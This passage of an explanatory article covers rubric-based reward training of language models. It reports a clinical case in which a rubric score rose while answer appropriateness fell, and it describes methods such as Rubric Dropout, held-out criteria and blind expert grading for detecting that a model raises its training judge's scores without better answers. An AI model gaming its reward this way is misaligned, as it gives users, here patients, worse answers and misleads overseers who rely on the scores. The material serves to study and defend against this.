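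GPT-5.4 both wrote the new criteria and graded the final test, so the gain may partly reflect its own preferences. The trained 4-billion-parameter model also outscored Claude Sonnet 4.6, which got 67.4, and this is another reason to doubt that the test measures script quality in general. However, some independent evidence supports the gain. Claude Sonnet 5 also preferred RARE's scripts to those from the fixed rubrics. Five computer science PhD students compared 60 pairs, with three ratings per pair. The majority favoured RARE in 38 pairs and the fixed rubrics in 13, and the other nine were ties or unresolved.

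#### Higher scores and worse answers

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes a case in which a rubric score rose while quality fell. The researchers trained a model on clinical consultations, rewarding it for its total score across the rubric's criteria. Coverage (how much of the expected content the answers included) rose by 5 points, but appropriateness fell by 28 points, to less than half the untrained model's level. The loss appeared only on criteria the researchers held out from training, so the usual score would have shown an improvement.

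Two other judges also compared the trained and untrained models' answers in pairs, without a rubric. DeepSeek V4 Pro preferred the untrained model's answer in about two thirds of pairs, and GPT-5.6 Luna preferred it in nearly all. A judge from the same family as the training judge found a smaller loss. The share of the physicians' criteria on which that judge passed the model's answers while DeepSeek failed them rose from about a quarter before training to nearly half after.

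These independent graders were also models, so establishing how much worse the answers were for patients would require grades from physicians. The experiment does show that the training score drifted away from other judges' assessments. That disagreement is too large to dismiss, especially since it appeared when the judges graded without a rubric.

### Revising a rubric without losing the comparison

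Developers can remove some rubric defects before training starts. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) compares a stronger and a weaker model's answers to the same prompt. It drops a criterion if the weaker model's answers pass it over 10 percentage points more often, or if an evasive answer could meet it. This test is easy to run, but it assumes that the stronger model's answers are better, and a stronger model may also be better at sounding right. People can catch other faults. In *ClinAlign* (2026), rubrics revised by doctors gave better training results than the machine-written drafts.

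In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family grade the same answers to unfamiliar tasks every 20 training steps. If the training judge's scores rise while the other's fall, the model has probably learned to raise the training judge's scores without improving its answers. A judge that is always too strict can't cause this pattern, because it lowers early and late scores alike. As a remedy, the method leaves out a random selection of criteria at each step so that the model can't adapt to one fixed rubric.

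Held-out criteria work in a similar way. A developer with 20 criteria might train on 15 and use the other 5 only for testing. These five must cover different qualities from the 15, since scores on near-copies would rise along with the training scores. They also stop being an independent test if she keeps choosing the training run that scores best on them. Any fault the rubric's author never thought of will be missing from both sets.

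Revising a rubric can fix newly discovered faults, but it makes scores from before and after the change hard to compare. Suppose system A scored 82% under version 1 of a rubric, and system B scores 75% under the stricter version 2. If A's stored outputs score only 70% under version 2, then B is 5 points ahead, although it was 7 points behind on the original scores. The developer can learn this only if she kept A's outputs and regrades them under version 2 with the same judge.

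Keeping two rubrics is often simpler. The training rubric can change as often as necessary, as in RARE, while a fixed one measures progress. The fixed rubric will eventually saturate or turn out to have a defect. When the developer replaces it, she can grade one set of outputs with both the old and new versions, as she would when replacing a judge. She should also keep testing the model on criteria she removed from training, because it may lose a quality once nothing rewards it.

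Fresh human grades are the most direct check and the most expensive, and none of these comparisons replaces them. At several points during training, experts can compare a random sample of new outputs with earlier ones, without knowing which are which. They should judge the named quality before they see the rubric, or they may reproduce its mistakes. If the rubric scores keep rising while the experts increasingly prefer the earlier outputs, the developer should stop training on that rubric and read the outputs where the scores and the experts disagree most.
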